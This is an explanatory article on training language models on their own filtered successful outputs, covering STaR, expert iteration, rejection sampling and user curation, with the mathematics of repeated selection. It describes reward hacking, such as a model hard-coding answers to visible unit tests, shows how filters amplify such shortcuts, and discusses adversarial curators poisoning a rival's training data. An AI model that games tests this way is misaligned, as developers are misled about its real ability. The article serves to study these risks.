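# Outcome-filtered self-training and the goals of AI models

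## How models are trained on their own successful outputs

Outcome-filtered self-training is a way to improve an AI model by training it on its own successful outputs. Developers give the model a set of problems, collect its attempts, keep those that pass some test of success, and train the model to imitate them. They often repeat the cycle with the improved model. Solutions written by human experts are expensive and scarce, whereas a model can produce as many attempts as its developers are willing to pay for. Training on the model's own solutions can also work better. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) found that Google's PaLM 2 models improved more when trained on their own correct solutions to competition mathematics and programming problems than when trained on solutions written by people.

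So the method can make a model more skilled. It is less clear whether the method also changes what the model tends to do and, if so, whether the person who writes the test of success decides the direction of that change.

A trace is one complete attempt by a model at a problem, consisting of the reasoning it writes out, any actions it takes (such as running a program), and its final answer. A success filter is the rule for choosing which traces enter the training set.

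### Training by imitation

The training step itself is supervised fine-tuning. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Supervised fine-tuning takes a fixed set of example outputs and adjusts the model's parameters so that those outputs become more probable. Singh and colleagues write the quantity to minimise as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\right]$$

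where $x$ is the problem, $y$ an example output, $y_t$ its $t$-th token and $\theta$ the model's parameters. In words: for each token of the example, find the probability that the model gave it, and push that probability up.

Developers use the same formula in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict huge quantities of text. In later training, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), they leave the prompt out of the calculation, so that the model learns only to produce responses, and they take steps that are typically ten to a hundred times smaller. The model's behaviour can still change a great deal. In Lambert's example, a model fresh from pretraining responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more quiz questions, about Germany and Italy. After fine-tuning on instructions paired with responses, it answers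 that the capital is Paris.

The formula does not distinguish the parts of a trace that contributed to its success from the parts that did not. If a kept trace contains both a sound proof step and a needless apology, training makes both more likely. Failed traces are discarded, so the model never trains on them as examples of what to avoid. Developers who want negative feedback need other methods, such as the one named in Lambert's title, which trains the model by comparing better responses with worse ones.

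### Ten attempts at one problem

Suppose a model makes ten attempts to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The exercise comes with three tests, which the model can read. Four attempts produce a correct function, and five have ordinary bugs and fail. The remaining attempt passes the tests without computing a median. Its function checks whether the input is one of the three lists in the tests, returns the expected number if it is, and returns zero otherwise.

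A filter that runs the three tests keeps five of the ten traces, and all five enter the training set with equal weight. Filtering raises the share of traces that special-case the tests from one in ten to one in five. This happens because different kinds of trace have different pass rates, meaning the share of each kind that the filter keeps. Of the nine traces that tried to compute a median, four passed (44%), while the only trace that special-cased the tests passed (100%). One trace is far too few to estimate a rate from, but it illustrates the mechanism. Selection pressure is this tendency of filtering to make a kind of trace more common when it passes more often than the average trace.

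The share of correct solutions also rose, from four in ten to four in five. A developer who looks only at the test score after training will probably see a better model, and in one sense will be right. If the developer had added a dozen hidden tests with other lists, the filter would have kept the four correct traces and rejected the fifth, with the same model and the same ten attempts.

Special-casing the tests is an example of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the measure developers use for training or evaluation without doing what they intended.

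### The Self-Taught Reasoner

An influential early version of the procedure for language models is the Self-Taught Reasoner, introduced in *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). Models answered hard questions better when they first wrote out their reasoning, but few datasets included written reasoning to learn from. Most had only questions and answers. The method therefore starts with a pretrained model, a large set of questions with an answer key, and a few worked examples (ten, for instance) that spell out the reasoning.

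1. Put the worked examples in front of each question, a technique known as few-shot prompting, and let the model write its reasoning and then an answer. The model gets one attempt per question and always takes the most probable next token.
2. Compare each answer with the key and keep the traces that match.
3. For every question the model got wrong, ask again with the correct answer marked in the prompt as a hint. One such prompt asks where grapes go just before checking out and labels "grocery cart" as correct. Keep the new trace if it ends in the right answer.
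4. Delete the hints and fine-tune on all the kept traces together, starting from the original pretrained model.
5. Use the newly trained model to write the next round of traces. Stop when the score stops rising.

The method includes hints because a model that learns only from questions it already answers correctly soon runs out of new ones to learn from. Zelikman and colleagues call this part of the method rationalization. The name fits because the model writes a justification for an answer it was given, and the justification then goes into the training set as though the model had reached the answer without the hint.

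The procedure also approximates a standard update from reinforcement learning. If $\hat r_i$ is the reasoning that the model writes for question $x_i$, $\hat y_i$ its answer and $y_i$ the answer in the key, training moves the parameters in the direction

$$\sum_i \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\;\nabla \log p(\hat y_i, \hat r_i \mid x_i)\right]$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the two answers match and zero when they do not, regardless of the reasoning. Training, however, raises the probability of the reasoning and the answer together, so the model learns to imitate reasoning that the filter did not check. The method assumes, as Zelikman and colleagues state explicitly, that reasoning leading to right answers is better than reasoning leading to wrong ones.

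"STaR: Bootstrapping Reasoning With Reasoning" tested this method on GPT-J, a freely available model with 6 billion parameters. The tasks included CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems.

| What happened to GPT-J | CommonsenseQA (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting with worked examples, no training | 36.6 | 3.1 |
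| Fine-tuning on final answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

The best CommonsenseQA score came within half a percentage point of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about thirty times as large. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from near zero but remained low, and hints barely helped. The method worked better on addition. Accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% in a single round, and after sixteen rounds the model added numbers of up to five digits with 89.5% accuracy, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 examples without reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues also asked twenty crowdworkers to rank explanations for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation above the earlier one, which is some evidence that the reasoning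 improved along with the answers. These scores are now outdated, but researchers still build on the training loop.

The loop works only if the model can already solve some of the problems. It failed to improve GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition. The loop also works badly when guesses are often right. On CommonsenseQA, a random guess is correct one time in five, and simply picking the option closest in meaning to the question can reach about 30% without any reasoning.

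### Expert iteration and rejection sampling

Zelikman and colleagues were inspired by expert iteration, which *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. The method combines an "apprentice", a neural network that looks at a position and immediately proposes a move, with an "expert", a tree search that simulates thousands of continuations (normally 10,000 per move) and chooses the move it has explored most. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to generate positions, the expert finds a stronger move for each position, and the apprentice trains to imitate the expert. The search then uses the new apprentice's proposals to steer its simulations towards promising moves, so the expert improves too.

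A search guided by the network beat the same search without guidance in 97% of games, whereas doubling the number of simulations produced a win rate of only 56%. The final program started with only the rules of Hex and won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both ran 10,000 iterations. The Go program AlphaGo Zero uses the same idea, which was developed independently.

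Rejection sampling omits the search. In Lambert's account, developers draw many responses to each prompt, commonly ten to thirty or more, with enough randomness that the responses differ. A reward model, a second network trained to predict human preferences, scores the responses, and developers fine-tune on the best ones. They can take the top response to each prompt, so that every prompt contributes equally, or the top responses overall, which favors prompts whose responses score highly. In Lambert's worked example of the second method, with five prompts and four responses to each, one prompt supplies two of the five training examples and another supplies none.

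These methods differ most in where the improvement comes from. In expert iteration, the search finds moves that the network might never have proposed, and the network is trained to imitate all of them, regardless of who wins the game. In STaR and rejection sampling, the improvement comes from filtering outputs that the model produced unaided, except in STaR's hinted retries. STaR holds each trace to a fixed standard, so a hard question may contribute no examples. Rejection sampling that keeps the highest-ranked trace for each prompt contributes an example even when every attempt is bad.

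In practice, the distinctions between these methods have blurred. If a developer draws several samples per problem in STaR, each round looks much like rejection sampling that uses an answer key or test cases to judge the samples, as *V-STaR* (2024) notes. Singh and colleagues run such a loop for several rounds, with a pass-or-fail filter, and find that the gains shrink after the first couple. In work on language models, "expert iteration" often means repeated rounds of sampling, selecting the best traces and fine-tuning on them, without tree search.

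Developers also have to decide which model to train in each round. *AdaSTaR* (2025) divides the STaR family into methods that return to the original model every round and methods that keep training the latest one. Singh and colleagues returned to the original model. Compared with continuing from the latest model, this gave similar scores on the training task and much better scores on held-out tasks. Some side effects of self-training therefore seem to depend on the choice of starting model, which is separate from the filter.

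### Who sets the filter, and what it misses

Every filter checks some property that stands in for success, and somebody chose that property.

| Success filter | Who sets it | What passes | What it does not check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Whoever compiled the dataset | Traces whose final answer matches the key | How the model reached the answer; whether the key is right |
| Unit tests | The programmer who wrote them | Code that gives the expected output on the test inputs | Behaviour on any other input |
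| Reward model | The developer who trained it, and the people whose comparisons it learned from | Responses with a high predicted preference | Qualities that the comparisons did not capture; tricks that happen to score well |
| The model's own judgement | The developer picks the procedure, the model supplies the verdicts | Answers that most samples agree on, or that a judge model rates highly | Mistakes that the model makes consistently |
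| User approval | Users, and the company that decides what counts as approval | Responses that people like | Faults that users fail to notice; consequences that arrive later |

Answer keys are usually the least subjective filter, but they can still reflect their author's judgment. One CommonsenseQA question asks where Billy might be if he is buying coffee while he waits for his wife to arrive from France. The options include "airport", but the key gives "train station" as the correct answer. A model trained on outputs that match the key learns to agree with the key's author. In some runs, Zelikman and colleagues left hints in part of the training data so that the model would stay practiced at using them, and the model appears to have learned that the hinted answer is always marked correct. In one trace, it notes that people wait for flights at an airport, then immediately concludes that the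 answer is the train station.

Reward models are trained on pairs of responses. A person picks the better response in each pair, and the network learns a score $r$ for each response such that the probability of preferring the first is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. The score estimates what the raters would say, based on a limited number of their judgments. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2025), because people disagree and training data is finite, the reward model learns shortcuts, which a model trained against it can exploit to score higher than its responses deserve.

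When a question has no answer key, a model can supply one. Researchers sample many answers and treat the most common one as correct, a method that Singh and colleagues describe in earlier work on simple mathematics. Researchers can also ask a model to judge the answers. Lambert reports that strong judge models favour long answers and answers that resemble their own, so a model used as a judge will probably reinforce its own style. In these cases it is hard to say who "the filter's author" is, because the developer writes the procedure but the model determines which answers pass. The same difficulty arises with user approval, where many users make that judgment. Lambert calls human preference an indirect metric for what developers care about.

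### The claim and its rival

A model that special-cases a test once may have done so by chance. If it does so on many exercises, whenever it can read the tests, it has a disposition, which is a stable tendency to reason or act in a certain way across situations. A goal is an outcome that a model's behaviour serves to bring about across situations, by whatever means each situation offers, so attributing a goal to a model is a stronger claim than attributing a disposition. A model with the goal of passing tests would special-case them where that worked, and elsewhere it might edit the test file or look for the answers. Nobody could infer such a goal from the ten traces about medians, because a narrow habit of special-casing tests would have produced the same code.

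Training is goal-neutral if it adds skill without changing the model's other dispositions or goals. The claim under test is that outcome-filtered self-training is not goal-neutral. On this view, the procedure reinforces whatever dispositions help traces pass the filter, so whoever sets the filter influences which dispositions are reinforced, on purpose or by accident.

Zelikman and colleagues made an early form of this argument in an appendix. They wrote that STaR amplifies the reasoning that leads to correct solutions on a given dataset, so if a social bias helps the model match the answer key, STaR will amplify the bias too. They thought hints would make this worse, because a hint can draw out biased answers that the model would not have reached by itself. In a brief check, they found that when a question mentioned a woman but her sex had no bearing on the answer, the model's explanations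 seemed to ignore her sex. They gave two examples and called for a proper study.

Self-training also changed behavior that the answer check did not test. When Zelikman and colleagues dropped the worked examples from the prompts in later rounds of *STaR*, the model's reasoning drifted further and further from the style of those examples, although the method did not filter for style. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) had models give an answer and then a revised one. The base model sometimes rewrote its first answer heavily. After fine-tuning on its own error-correction traces, in the manner of STaR, it mostly avoided large edits and often changed nothing, even though the training was meant to teach it to correct itself. This is weak evidence about filters, however, because fine-tuning on a differently assembled set of corrections had a milder version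 of the same effect.

According to the opposing view, self-training does raise scores, but only by moving existing skill into the model's weights. The model could already do the task with luck, many samples or the help of a search, and after training it can do the same thing on the first try. Lambert describes a technique called best-of-N sampling, which generates and scores responses exactly as rejection sampling does but then returns the best one, with no training. If the opposing view is right, self-training is little more than a way to do that sampling and scoring once, during training, instead of every time the model is used.

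In the clearest example, Anthony and colleagues trained a network to imitate a plain tree search for the game Hex, before they began improving the expert. Without searching, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied. It chose each move in a single pass, where the search had used ten thousand simulations, and it would be strange to say that it had acquired a new aim in the process. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (Xiang, Snell and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes the behaviour of recent reasoning models as consistent with a search that has moved inside a single model. GPT-2's failure is also consistent with this, since a model with no skill to begin with produces no successful outputs for the filter to keep.

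A defender of this view can also correctly point out that the filter did not introduce special-casing in the median example, since the model already special-cased tests one time in ten. But the objection is about how often the model does this. A model that special-cases tests one time in five has the same repertoire as one that does so one time in ten, but it is more disposed to special-case, and its users will encounter the behavior twice as often.

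The disagreement therefore depends on how far a change in frequency generalizes beyond the training tasks. Skills can generalize: after training that gradually introduced longer sums, GPT-J solved many additions of nine and ten digits, lengths it had never trained on. If a habit such as special-casing spreads in the same way, from exercises with visible tests to work where nobody ran a filter, it is hard to defend the opposing view's claim that training "only" changes frequency, though that view mostly stands if the habit stays confined to the exercises.

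Even if habits spread widely, the filter's author may not be the one steering the model's behaviour. The worked examples in the prompt also affect it, as does the choice between restarting from the original model each round and continuing from the latest one. To show that the filter steers behaviour, an experimenter has to train the same model on the same problems, changing only the filter, and find that behaviour changes to match.

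## What the mathematics of repeated filtering predicts

If a model imitated its training set perfectly, we could calculate how far a filter would change it using ordinary conditional probability, without a theory of how neural networks learn. Real models imitate imperfectly, so the results are predictions to test against experiments, and some depend heavily on assumptions that real training only partly meets.

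### One round is conditioning on success

Take a single problem. Let $\pi_0(y)$ be the probability that the model writes trace $y$, and let $q$ be its overall pass rate on that problem. If a developer throws away the failures and the model learns to imitate the rest perfectly, the new model is

$$\pi_1(y) = \pi_0(y \mid \text{pass}) = \begin{cases}\pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ passes}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

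Keeping only the traces that pass updates the probability of each trace by Bayes' rule. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) calls this operation success conditioning. If half of all traces pass, every passing trace becomes twice as likely and every failing trace disappears. The passing traces keep their proportions to one another.

Now divide the traces by whether they show some disposition. It appears in a share $p$ of traces, which pass at rate $a$, while all other traces pass at rate $b$. Out of 1,000 traces, the filter keeps $1000\,pa$ that show the disposition and $1000\,(1-p)b$ that do not, so the disposition's share among kept traces is

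$$p' = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)b}$$

Dividing one count by the other gives a version that is easier to use over many rounds:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

Each round multiplies the odds of the disposition by the ratio of the two pass rates. Unless the disposition is universal or absent, its share stays the same if and only if $a = b$. The formula applies separately to every disposition, whether it is a liking for short answers, a habit of special-casing tests or, if selection can produce such a thing, a goal.

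Suppose 1% of traces use a shortcut that passes the tests 95% of the time, and the remaining traces pass 50% of the time. One round of filtering raises the shortcut's share to 1.9%. On a hard problem, where the remaining traces pass only 2% of the time, one round raises it to 32%. The shortcut passes equally often in both cases, but on the hard problem the filter discards nearly all the other traces. A developer who moves on to harder problems without fixing a flaw in the tests should therefore expect much stronger selection for any behavior that exploits it.

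The same formula shows that a habit becomes less common when traces containing it pass less often than the others. If a model stops to ask for missing information in 20% of its traces, and those traces pass 40% of the time against 50% for the others, one round lowers the habit's share to 16.7%, even if nobody disapproves of asking questions.

Small differences in pass rate have very little effect. In Russo's example, the original model picks equally often between two options that succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. One round of filtering raises the better option's share from 50% to 50.5%, and the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. A disposition that started at 1% of traces and kept the same small advantage in every round would need about 230 rounds to reach half of them. So filtering can be "not neutral" toward nearly every disposition and still matter for only a few.

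The pass rates also have to come from the same problem. Suppose a model trains on two equally common problems, an easy one with a 90% pass rate and a hard one with a 10% pass rate. It uses bullet points in half its traces on the easy problem and a tenth on the hard one, and they don't affect whether a trace passes on either problem. Bullet points appear in 30% of all traces but 46% of kept traces, because most kept traces come from the easy problem. A perfect imitator would use bullet points as often as before on each problem, but a real network may start using them more often in general. Keeping the same number of traces for each problem would avoid this.

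Some filters pick the highest-scoring of several candidates instead of applying a pass mark. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) proves that this kind of selection amplifies misaligned behaviour if higher scores are associated with more of it.

### Ten rounds, under three assumptions

Whether a rise from 1% to 1.9% is the end of the matter or the start of a takeover depends on what happens next.

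The developer may reuse the same problems with a filter that always gives the same result on the same trace. After one round of perfect imitation, the model writes only traces that pass. The filter then keeps everything, so both pass rates are 100% and the share stays at 1.9% in every later round.

If each round instead uses new problems on which the pass rates are again 95% and 50%, the odds grow by a factor of 1.9 per round, or about 613 over ten rounds, and the share reaches 86%. Under the same assumption, the habit of asking for missing information falls from 20% to 2.6%.

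Neither case is very realistic. A case in between would have fresh problems, but the ordinary traces would improve, closing half of the remaining gap to 95% after every round.

| Rounds completed | Same problems, perfect learning | Fresh problems, other traces catching up | Fresh problems, constant pass rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.9% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2 | 1.9% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
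| 5 | 1.9% | 3.0% | 20% |
| 10 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 86% |

The dramatic figure therefore requires both new problems and a disposition that keeps its advantage. If the model's ordinary skill improves quickly, the advantage disappears before it has compounded very far, although the disposition keeps the share it has already gained.

Real pipelines partly meet these assumptions. STaR reuses the same dataset every round, as do Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small language model, 1,000 planning tasks in each of three domains, kept the traces with valid plans, and fine-tuned the latest model on them for five generations. The number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld (stacking blocks) and in Sokoban (pushing boxes), and by 401% in Rovers (planning the work of robots on Mars). Most of the gain came in the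 first three generations. One would expect such a slowdown when problems run out, but selection did not stop after one round as it does in the first column. Tasks that the model could not solve earlier became solvable later and entered the training set for the first time. By the arithmetic above, a shortcut would gain most on these newly solvable tasks, since ordinary attempts at them still mostly fail.

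Constant pass rates are plausible if a developer makes the problems harder as the model improves, or if the filter involves chance, as user approval does. A user may like a response today and ignore the same response tomorrow, so even a perfect imitator cannot reach a 100% pass rate, and reused problems keep exerting selection pressure.

Perfect imitation is the assumption that real training most clearly violates. In the calculation, the kept traces completely determine the new model, so the starting model makes no difference. Singh and colleagues' scores on held-out tasks showed that the starting model does matter in practice, but the formula has no term for it.

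The training set also often differs from a plain collection of the latest successes. Early versions of Meta's chat model in *Llama 2* (2023) learned only from samples that the preceding version had produced. But Corrêa and colleagues pooled valid traces from all generations and kept one per task, preferring the shortest plan and, among ties, the trace with the fewest reasoning tokens. The second rule filters for brevity, yet later generations used about as many reasoning tokens as earlier ones, and often found longer plans because they solved tasks that needed them. A rule that only chooses among valid traces for the same task has little effect when there are few to choose from.

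### What one round cannot do

Since $a$ cannot exceed 100%, the new share $pa/q$ cannot exceed $p/q$. The overall pass rates in the two examples above are 50.45% and 2.93%, so in one round a disposition that starts at 1% can reach at most 2.0% on the ordinary problem and 34% on the hard one. The shortcut, which passes 95% of the time, comes close to both limits. Over several rounds, the limits on growth multiply. If half of all traces pass in each of ten rounds, the limit is about a thousandfold increase, which does not constrain a disposition that starts at 1%, because its share can grow at most a hundredfold.

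There is a similar limit on how far the whole model moves. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average, over traces from the new model, of the logarithm of how much more likely each trace has become. After exact conditioning, every trace that the new model writes is $1/q$ times as likely as before, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log\frac{1}{q}$$

With natural logarithms, $\log(1/q)$ is 0.68 for the ordinary problem and 3.5 for the hard one. If the filter involves chance, the divergence is at most $\log(1/q)$. If the filter's verdicts are fixed, conditioning is the smallest change, by this measure, that makes every trace pass. Any other model that always passes diverges from the original model by $\log(1/q)$ plus its own divergence from $\pi_1$.

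This is probably the best mathematical support for the view that self-training leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that a version of this divergence, measured on the new task, predicted how much a model forgot of its earlier skills. In the paper's language-model experiments, a quadratic function of the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Reinforcement learning from a pass-or-fail reward changed the model little and left its scores on unrelated benchmarks nearly unchanged, whereas fine-tuning on fixed outside examples caused substantial forgetting.

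But a rare disposition can change a lot in relative terms even when the total divergence is small. Moving a disposition from 1% to 1.9% accounts for only 0.003 of the 0.68, so a model can keep all its old skills while a rare habit nearly doubles in frequency.

Filtering cannot select a disposition that never appears, since $p = 0$ gives $p' = 0$. A finite sample can also miss a rare disposition. If one trace in 10,000 shows it, a batch of 1,000 traces will contain no example about 90% of the time. Russo notes that success conditioning has no forced exploration, so progress can stall if the model settles on a narrow set of behaviours. Developers can get around this by helping the model produce traces, as STaR does with hints and expert iteration does with search. A real network might also combine two habits into a new one, which the formula does not cover.

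Finally, Russo proves that exact conditioning cannot lower the success rate that it conditions on. The guarantee covers the filter's criterion, which may not be what the developer wants. For that case he gives an exact result at each decision the model makes. Compared with filtering on the true objective, filtering on a stand-in changes the immediate improvement by the factor

$$\sqrt{\frac{\tilde{I}}{I}} \times \text{correlation}$$

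where $I$ measures how much the choice of action affects true success, relative to the average success rate, and $\tilde I$ measures the same for the stand-in. The correlation is between the advantages that actions have under the two criteria. A stand-in can therefore beat the true objective if it separates good actions from bad ones more sharply. If the correlation is negative, filtering makes the model worse at what the developer wanted, and a sharper filter makes it worse faster.

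Russo illustrates this with 100 options. Ninety-nine have an average reward of 0.5 but often yield close to zero or close to one, and the last reliably gives about 0.9. Keeping only attempts whose reward exceeds a moderately high threshold picks out the reliable option better than filtering in proportion to reward. If the threshold is too high, the filter mostly keeps lucky attempts at the other 99, and average performance falls below where it started.

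### The same update as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model by adjusting it to earn more reward, and its simplest method for language models is called REINFORCE. With a reward $R$ of one for a pass and zero for a failure, the expected reward is the pass rate $q$, and REINFORCE moves the parameters in the direction that STaR approximates:

$$\nabla q = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

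Fine-tuning on successes that the current model has just produced moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid R(y) = 1\right] = \frac{\nabla q}{q} = \nabla \log q$$

The first equality follows from the definition of a conditional average, which is the average over all traces, with failures counted as zero, divided by the probability of success. The two directions are therefore identical on any one problem, and only the step size differs. Russo proves a version of this, as do Corrêa and colleagues, and *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the form with the logarithm. A developer who trains a model only to imitate successes is still optimising a reward, even if nobody has written one down. Corrêa and colleagues therefore warn that if users decide which outputs become training data, their choices act as a hidden reward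 that could conflict with the developer's safety training.

When there are many problems, the effect of the factor $1/q$ depends on how the developer averages the kept traces. If the developer pools them all with equal weight, easy problems contribute more traces, which cancels the factor, and training raises the average pass rate. If the developer averages over each problem's successes separately, the factor stays, and, as *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, problems with rare successes get more weight. A problem with a 2% pass rate then counts 25 times as much as one with a 50% pass rate. According to *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025), rejection sampling done this way nearly maximises the logarithm of the success rate, and comes closer with more samples.

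With few samples the effect is weaker, because a hard problem often yields no success and drops out. Ten attempts at the 2% problem produce at least one success only 18% of the time, which cuts its weight from 25 times that of the easier problem to about 4.6 times. Even so, weighting each problem separately changes what gets selected, because it gives extra weight to the problems on which a reliable shortcut gains most.

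The equivalence holds for on-policy data, meaning traces sampled from the current model. After one training step, the traces are slightly out of date. *On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning on a fixed dataset equals a policy gradient (the REINFORCE direction) in which each example carries an extra weight of one divided by the probability that the model gives it. With fresh samples this weight cancels out, because a trace with a probability of 1% gets a weight of 100 but turns up only 1% of the time. In a fixed dataset nothing cancels it, so unlikely examples have a very large effect on the update. Multiplying each token's loss by the token's probability removes the weight. With that change, training on worked mathematics solutions raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 15.7 points, compared with 2.1 points for ordinary fine-tuning.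 Those solutions were not the model's own, so the difference between the two methods is probably smaller in self-training.

Most developers take many steps on each batch, since producing traces uses more resources than training on them. According to Russo, the later steps are no longer policy-gradient steps for the current model, but they still lead towards the conditioned model $\pi_1$ from the start of this section. *RL-STaR* (2024) argues that STaR's training dynamics differ fundamentally from those of policy-gradient methods, and that STaR can gradually suppress wrong intermediate steps if the original model already leans towards correct ones. This is consistent with the equivalence, which concerns the direction of a single step, but it means that theorems about where policy-gradient training ends up may not apply to STaR.

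### Dropping failures instead of penalising them

Many reinforcement learning methods give failures a negative reward, whereas outcome-filtered self-training leaves them out. With on-policy data, this changes the size of the expected update but not its direction. Probabilities sum to one, so the average of $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own traces is zero, and adding a constant to every reward leaves the expected update unchanged. Rewards of +1 and −1 therefore give twice the expected update of rewards of 1 and 0. Updates from individual batches will still differ because the sampling noise is different.

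Shenfeld and colleagues tested this by comparing methods with and without fresh samples, and with and without negative examples. REINFORCE with rewards of one and zero moved the model about as little as GRPO, a popular method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt and so makes some of them less likely. Fresh sampling, rather than the use of negative examples, seems to keep the change small.

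The two approaches differ when the data is older. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues, 2025) shows that naively penalising failures gives an objective with no upper limit, because training can keep improving it by driving the probability of a single failed trace towards zero. In the paper's experiments, the output of models trained this way eventually degenerated. Dropping the failures makes training stable, but it is equivalent to adding a pull towards the model that produced the data, so the model makes less progress before it needs new samples.

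Despite that stability, Llama 3 8B was substantially less accurate on grade-school mathematics problems when it trained only on successes than when it also trained on failures, with a penalty that fades as the failed traces become unlikely. Accuracy was highest when successes carried about 10% to 20% of the total weight.

Success-only training therefore cannot directly remove a bad disposition. The disposition becomes less common only when traces without it pass the filter more often than traces with it. Penalizing failed traces does not help with a disposition that appears in successful ones, because the penalty does not apply to them.

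### Selection by preference

Many filters compare outputs instead of passing or failing each one. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where a user sees several outputs and picks one. Image services such as Midjourney work this way, with Midjourney offering four versions of each picture. The picked images end up in public datasets, and later models train on them.

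In their model, users choose among $K$ outputs, and the chance of picking output $x$ is proportional to $e^{r(x)}$, where $r$ is a reward that represents users' taste. If the next model imitates the picked outputs perfectly, and $K$ is large, then

$$\pi_{t+1}(x) = \pi_t(x)\,\frac{e^{r(x)}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}\left[e^{r}\right]}$$

This is the conditioning formula again, with $e^{r(x)}$ in place of the pass rate. Selection is weaker when $K$ is small, and one round can make an output at most $K$ times as likely.

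Applying the formula $t$ times gives $\pi_t(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{t\,r(x)}$, which is also the solution to a familiar problem in training from human feedback:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{t}$$

Developers who train on a reward usually subtract such a penalty from it to keep the model close to where it started. Repeated curation optimises the same trade-off, but the penalty weakens each round without anyone having chosen the schedule. Its weight is one after the first round and a tenth after the tenth.

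Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of $e^r$ rises every round by an amount proportional to its variance. The process therefore stops only when all remaining outputs score equally, which is the neutrality condition $a = b$ applied to every pair of outputs. If the original model gives the top-scoring outputs some probability, the model in the limit produces only those outputs, in their original proportions. Like a pass-or-fail filter, curation keeps the best outputs the original model could already produce and removes the rest, including outputs that users liked only slightly less.

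They checked this with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each of ten rounds, the generator made 50,000 images, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them using a reward computed from an image classifier's output. When the reward was the classifier's probability that an image showed an airplane, the generator ended up producing almost only airplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in its classification, whatever the class. Selecting for clear pictures in this way still made the proportions of the ten classes drift further apart every round, because the classifier is more confident about some classes than others.

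### Mixing in reference data

The process changes if every round also includes unfiltered data, such as real photographs or outputs of the original model. Ferbach and colleagues show that the average of $e^r$ still ends up above its starting point, but the model can remain within a fixed distance of the reference data forever. Their bound applies when curated outputs make up less than $1/K$ of the training set, where $K$ is the number of options to choose from. With four options, the limit is a quarter, and if curated outputs make up a fifth, the KL divergence from the reference never exceeds 1.4.

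In the earlier example, the shortcut starts at 1% of traces, and traces that use it pass 95% of the time, against 50% for the rest. If those pass rates never change and there is no reference data, the shortcut eventually takes over completely. If half of each training set consists of unfiltered traces from the original model, the filter still raises the shortcut's share, but the effect stops compounding and the share settles at 5.3%. In the image experiment, a training set with two thirds real photographs kept the ten classes roughly equal while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

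### Curators who disagree, and preferences that move

The results so far assume that the filter selects for a single preference and that this preference stays fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) drops the first assumption. In its scenario, a company pays people to pick bad outputs on a rival's platform so that the rival's next model learns the wrong preferences. Each round's update is then a weighted average of the updates that honest users and malicious users would each produce alone.

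The result depends on the covariance between the two groups' rewards. Average reward still rises if outputs that honest users like also tend to score well with malicious users. If the covariance is negative, the increase is no longer guaranteed, and the reward may oscillate or settle below its maximum.

According to Wei and Zhang's formula for large $K$, if all curators are honest and favour the first of two styles of output by two to one, that style's share rises to 100%. If a fifth of the curators are malicious and favour the second style by four to one, the first style's share stops at 87%. The malicious curators cannot reverse the outcome, but they can keep the second style from dying out, because their picks multiply its share by a larger factor as it becomes rarer. Wei and Zhang also find that adding real data does not by itself guarantee protection against such an attack.

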